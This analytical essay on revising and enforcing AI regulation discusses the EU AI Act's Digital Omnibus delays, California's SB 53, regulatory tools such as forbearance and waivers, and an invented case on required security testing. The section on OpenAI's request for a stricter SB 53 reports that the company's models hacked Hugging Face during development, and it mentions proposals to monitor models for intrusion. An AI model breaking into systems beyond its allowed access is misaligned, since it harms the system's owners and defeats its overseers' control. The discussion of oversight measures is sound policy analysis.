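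Adding an unnecessary safeguard is usually an easier mistake to undo. If lawmakers repeal the safeguard after a year, companies have lost one year's compliance costs, say $20 million. Adding it to prevent the same $1.8 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance that it is needed is above 20 ÷ 1,820, or about 1%. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 about building on wild land. They argued that when a decision can't be reversed and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in itself.

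Caution can also do irreversible harm. If a safety rule delays a medicine, repealing the rule later does not help the patients who died waiting, and a start-up that closed because of compliance costs will probably not reopen. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. The formula can account for the harms of caution. If the security rule also held up medical research worth $3 billion, S would be $3.2 billion, and lawmakers could drop the rule if the probability that it was needed was below 64%.

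People can also imagine a catastrophe behind almost any rule, so a lawmaker who cites irreversible harm to justify one should be able to explain how it makes that harm less likely. That is easy for a rule requiring protection against the theft of a dangerous model, but hard for one requiring a summary of training data. Legislatures often leave unnecessary rules in place for decades, so a new safeguard is easy to reverse only if someone has to reconsider it by a fixed date.

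### Tools between full enforcement and repeal

Guidance is the quickest tool, because it explains a duty without changing it. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on interviews with companies and civil-society groups about the AI Act. One company's head of research asked for something like a 20-page brochure in place of long legal texts. Guidance helps confused companies, but it does nothing about those that understand the rule and ignore it.

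Forbearance leaves the duty in force but suspends penalties for a time. The regulator should announce an end date and exclude serious or deliberate violations. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that staff shortages would create an enforcement moratorium in practice anyway. He warned that a formal one would also protect companies that committed deliberate and very serious violations. Michael Kolain of another German group, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, suggested a two-year break from strict enforcement for small and medium-sized companies only.

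Regulators may not have the power to promise this. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that it would not penalise large employers the following year for failing to offer the health insurance that a statute required. Under Price's test, officials need authorisation from Congress before they exempt a whole group like this. An American agency without that authority would be safer announcing that it will investigate the largest developers first, which would let small companies know they are a lower priority without promising them immunity.

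To get a waiver, a company has to explain why it can't comply and propose another way to protect people. The regulator learns something from each application, which makes waivers practical for rules that cover only a few frontier developers. If a rule covers thousands of employers, the applications could overwhelm the regulator. Companies with good lawyers will also tend to get more waivers, so the regulator should publish its decisions and reasons.

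Lawmakers can also phase in deadlines or narrow a rule's scope. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, does both. Companies whose AI image, sound or text generators were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking the output as artificial. New systems got no extra time. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people or, under the general definition, property.

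Narrowing a rule's scope is appropriate when the duty does little good for some of those it covers. But companies often decide for themselves whether they are still covered, as New York employers do under Local Law 144. The Commission had proposed ending the registration duty for systems that companies judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Two EU data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected that this would encourage companies to claim undeserved exemptions. Lawmakers kept the duty but reduced the information required. Regulators will at least be able to count the companies that register an exemption, which New York cannot do.

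### Planning for revision

These tools work better when lawmakers decide in advance what they want to learn from them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that both revised rules as knowledge improved and took steps to produce that knowledge. They found few. One was air pollution regulation, where a statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. When the agency introduced a disputed limit on fine particles in 1997, the government also funded years of research on the particles' effects. An independent team reanalysed the main health studies and largely confirmed them, and in 2006 the agency tightened the daily limit.

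Under planned adaptation, the regulator revises a rule in response to evidence about harm, not the number of violators. Companies also have less to gain from breaking a rule in the hope that it will be repealed, if they believe the regulator will follow the plan.

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, examines how far eight recent EU digital laws allow for revision. He asks whether each law requires officials to collect data on its effects, defines what should trigger a revision, sets a procedure for it, and makes an institution responsible for learning from experience. He also argues that a law should allow both tightening and loosening, because allowing only the first risks over-regulation and allowing only the second risks capture by industry.

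The AI Act requires annual reviews of its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and reviews of broader parts every four years. But almost none of the eight laws gives regulators continuous data from companies, so officials may begin a scheduled review with little evidence of the rule's effects.

Schrepel uses the AI Act's history to show the limits of broad wording, which some lawmakers hope will let them avoid revision. The first draft, from 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could serve almost any purpose, so it did not fit the draft's categories even on a generous reading. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which was fairly easy only because they had not yet adopted the Act.

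### Who can change what

| Rule | Who can change it | Main check on the change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object within three months, and either can extend that period by three more |
| The AI Act's application dates and core definitions | Parliament and the Council, by a new law | The full legislative procedure |
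| SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds | California's legislature | A new statute, which the governor can veto |
| A company's voluntary safety framework | The company | Mainly publicity and its own promises |

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which contain the law's thresholds. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. The Commission has more power over its threshold but no fixed date for using it.

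Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) argue in *A question of style?* that the EU tries to anticipate risks and cover them with one comprehensive set of rules, which leaves little room to learn from experience. American legislators, mostly in the states, respond to particular risks once these are clearly present, and other states can then copy what works. They conclude that American rules, though piecemeal, are more stringent in practice because authorities can enforce them more easily. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Trein adds that adjusting the EU's rules in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of them.

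Recent events fit this account only in part. The EU took less than eight months to turn the Digital Omnibus from a proposal into law, but the compute threshold did not change, even though the Commission could have changed it by an easier procedure. Political will seems to have mattered more than procedure in both cases. The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. And American rules can be specific but go unenforced, as Local Law 144 shows. The argument about learning is stronger. If New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports yields better information than California's 15-day deadline, California can copy it, whereas the EU has only one version of its rule and cannot make such a comparison internally.

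### The Digital Omnibus and the high-risk deadlines

The Omnibus's most disputed change postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, the start moved 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved a year, to 2 August 2028.

These duties had not yet begun to apply, so no company had violated them. Lawmakers were responding to expected noncompliance. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons in the law's preamble: technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to oversee the rules.

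The harmonised standards were late. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by the end of August, but the standards bodies had not published them by November. About 35 were in preparation, and companies estimated that complying with a single one usually takes at least 12 months. Publication in mid-2026 would have left them a few months at most. They could still have complied without the standards by paying for expert opinions, so compliance was possible but expensive and uncertain, especially for small firms. The study had support from the German AI Association, an industry group, but the missed dates are not a matter of opinion.

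Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and in February 2026 the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to eTrade for all. But a missing authority mostly prevents enforcement, and a company can obey a rule that nobody is yet enforcing. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need approval from an outside body that a national authority has to designate. For recruitment or credit software, missing authorities are therefore a much weaker reason for the delay than missing standards. The missing authorities did put honest companies at a disadvantage. One interviewee complained to Hacker and colleagues that firms that took the Act seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it.

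The missing standards explain much of the delay but little of the rest of the Omnibus. They don't explain why lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component or moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into separate product rules. They also don't fully explain the dates. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards arrive early.

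Critics mainly objected that the delay rewarded those who had caused it. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, repeats a charge by civil-society and standards groups that the companies asking for more time were mainly responsible for the late standards. Hacker and colleagues report that large companies, often mostly American technology and consulting firms, dominate the committees that write standards. That gave them the opportunity to cause delay, but it doesn't prove that they did so deliberately. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, warns that reopening rules before they apply sets a precedent that lets powerful companies treat implementation as a second chance to weaken them.

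Some in industry wanted the Omnibus to go further. Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but regretted that the proposal did not raise the "outdated" compute threshold. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, called a delay urgent but feared that rushing the law through would leave other problems unresolved for years.

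The postponement also exempts more systems from the duties, a less visible effect that may last longest. Under the amended Act, the duties generally do not cover a high-risk system that reached the market before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells its first unit on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Moving the start date by 16 months therefore exempts systems that first reach the market during those months, some of them for as long as companies sell them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

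Missing standards were a good reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, a weaker reason to postpone everything else, and no reason to enlarge the exemption for existing systems. Lawmakers could have kept the original cut-off date for that exemption. They could also have started some transparency duties on time, as the EDPB, the EDPS and BEUC suggested. Another option, proposed by Hacker and colleagues, was to postpone the duties by 12 months, making them binding in August 2027, and to wait another 12 months before enforcing them.

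The Omnibus also changed a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. One provider told Hacker and colleagues that it was amazed how many people had done nothing about this. That is only one company's impression, but the researchers also found that companies did not know what level of understanding was "sufficient", even after the Commission had issued guidance. Lawmakers now ask companies only to take measures that support their staff's understanding, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

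Unclear wording was a good reason to rewrite Article 4. The new text is clearer, but it also demands less, and authorities had not yet tried to enforce the old one. BEUC had argued against an even weaker version in the Commission's proposal, saying that enforcement cases were lacking only because enforcement had barely begun. The harm from poorly trained staff is seldom irreversible, so lawmakers could accept some risk here. They still can't tell whether companies would have obeyed a clear version of the original duty.

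### OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53

In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing for signs that they were breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

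Companies asked the EU for more time because they expected difficulties with duties that had not begun, whereas OpenAI asked California for new duties after an accident. The accident exposed a gap in SB 53, which does not itself require developers to monitor a model during a test. Better enforcement of the existing duties would close that gap only if a company's own framework promised such monitoring.

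OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. It had already adopted stricter safeguards, which it said brought "great cost and delays", and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive requirements could act as a "moat" protecting established developers from newcomers. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

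The legislature could largely meet this objection by applying the new duties only to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its heaviest duties. OpenAI's motives would then matter little. A common requirement would also remove the excuse that a careful company cannot afford safeguards its rivals lack. Tightening the law should not affect California's lawsuit over the July attack, since a new duty doesn't excuse past conduct.

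### An invented case

Suppose a law requires developers of advanced AI models to commission an independent test of their defences against theft by 1 January. The test costs $2 million. In March, journalists report that 30 of 44 developers have filed no results, and some legislators call for repeal. The law lets the regulator extend the deadline by up to a year.

The regulator first finds that four of the 30 have models too small for the law to cover. That leaves 26 violators among 40 developers, or 65%. The regulator then asks why they missed the deadline. The accredited testers had time for only 14 tests. Twelve of the 26 developers had booked a test and are still waiting, while the other 14 never contacted a tester.

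Next, the regulator looks at what the tests achieve. The 14 completed tests uncovered a serious flaw at three developers. The regulator estimates that such a flaw, left alone, carries a 10% chance of theft within a year, with average damage of $200 million. If developers repair what the tests find, the expected saving per test in the first year is

3/14 × 10% × $200 million ≈ $4.3 million

This is more than twice the cost. Fourteen is a small sample, but developers that tested on time are probably more careful than the rest, so the true saving may be higher.

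The regulator has so far sent one reminder and fined nobody, so it has not tried serious enforcement. But no fine could have produced more than 14 tests. It therefore accredits more testers, enough to examine the remaining 26 developers within a year, and compares its options:

- Repeal would save those developers $52 million in testing costs, but leave expected damage of about $111 million in the first year alone.
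- Fining all 26 at once would punish 12 of them for a shortage they did not cause, and would not speed up the tests.
- Extending the deadline by a year, with tests at a steady pace, would leave each developer untested for six months on average. Expected damage would be about $56 million.
- If five developers account for half the risk and the testers examine them first, expected damage falls to about $39 million at no extra cost.

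The regulator chooses the last option. To avoid rewarding the 14 developers that never tried to comply, it fines each of them $1 million. The 12 that had booked a test are not fined. Delaying a $2 million payment for a year saved each of the 14 about $100,000 in interest at 5%, and a developer that saw a 30% chance of repeal could expect to save another $600,000. The fine exceeds the combined savings of about $700,000.

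A stolen model cannot be recovered, so the regulator does not rely on average damage when dealing with the most dangerous models. The five riskiest developers must keep those models on isolated computers and limit access to a few named employees until they pass their tests.

The regulator also announces in advance what result would lead it to recommend less testing. At $2 million each, the tests pay for themselves in the first year if at least four of the 40 developers (10%) have a serious flaw. If the next 26 tests find none, the total will stay at three, and the average saving will be $1.5 million per test. The regulator would then recommend that the legislature limit future testing to developers whose models could do severe damage if stolen.
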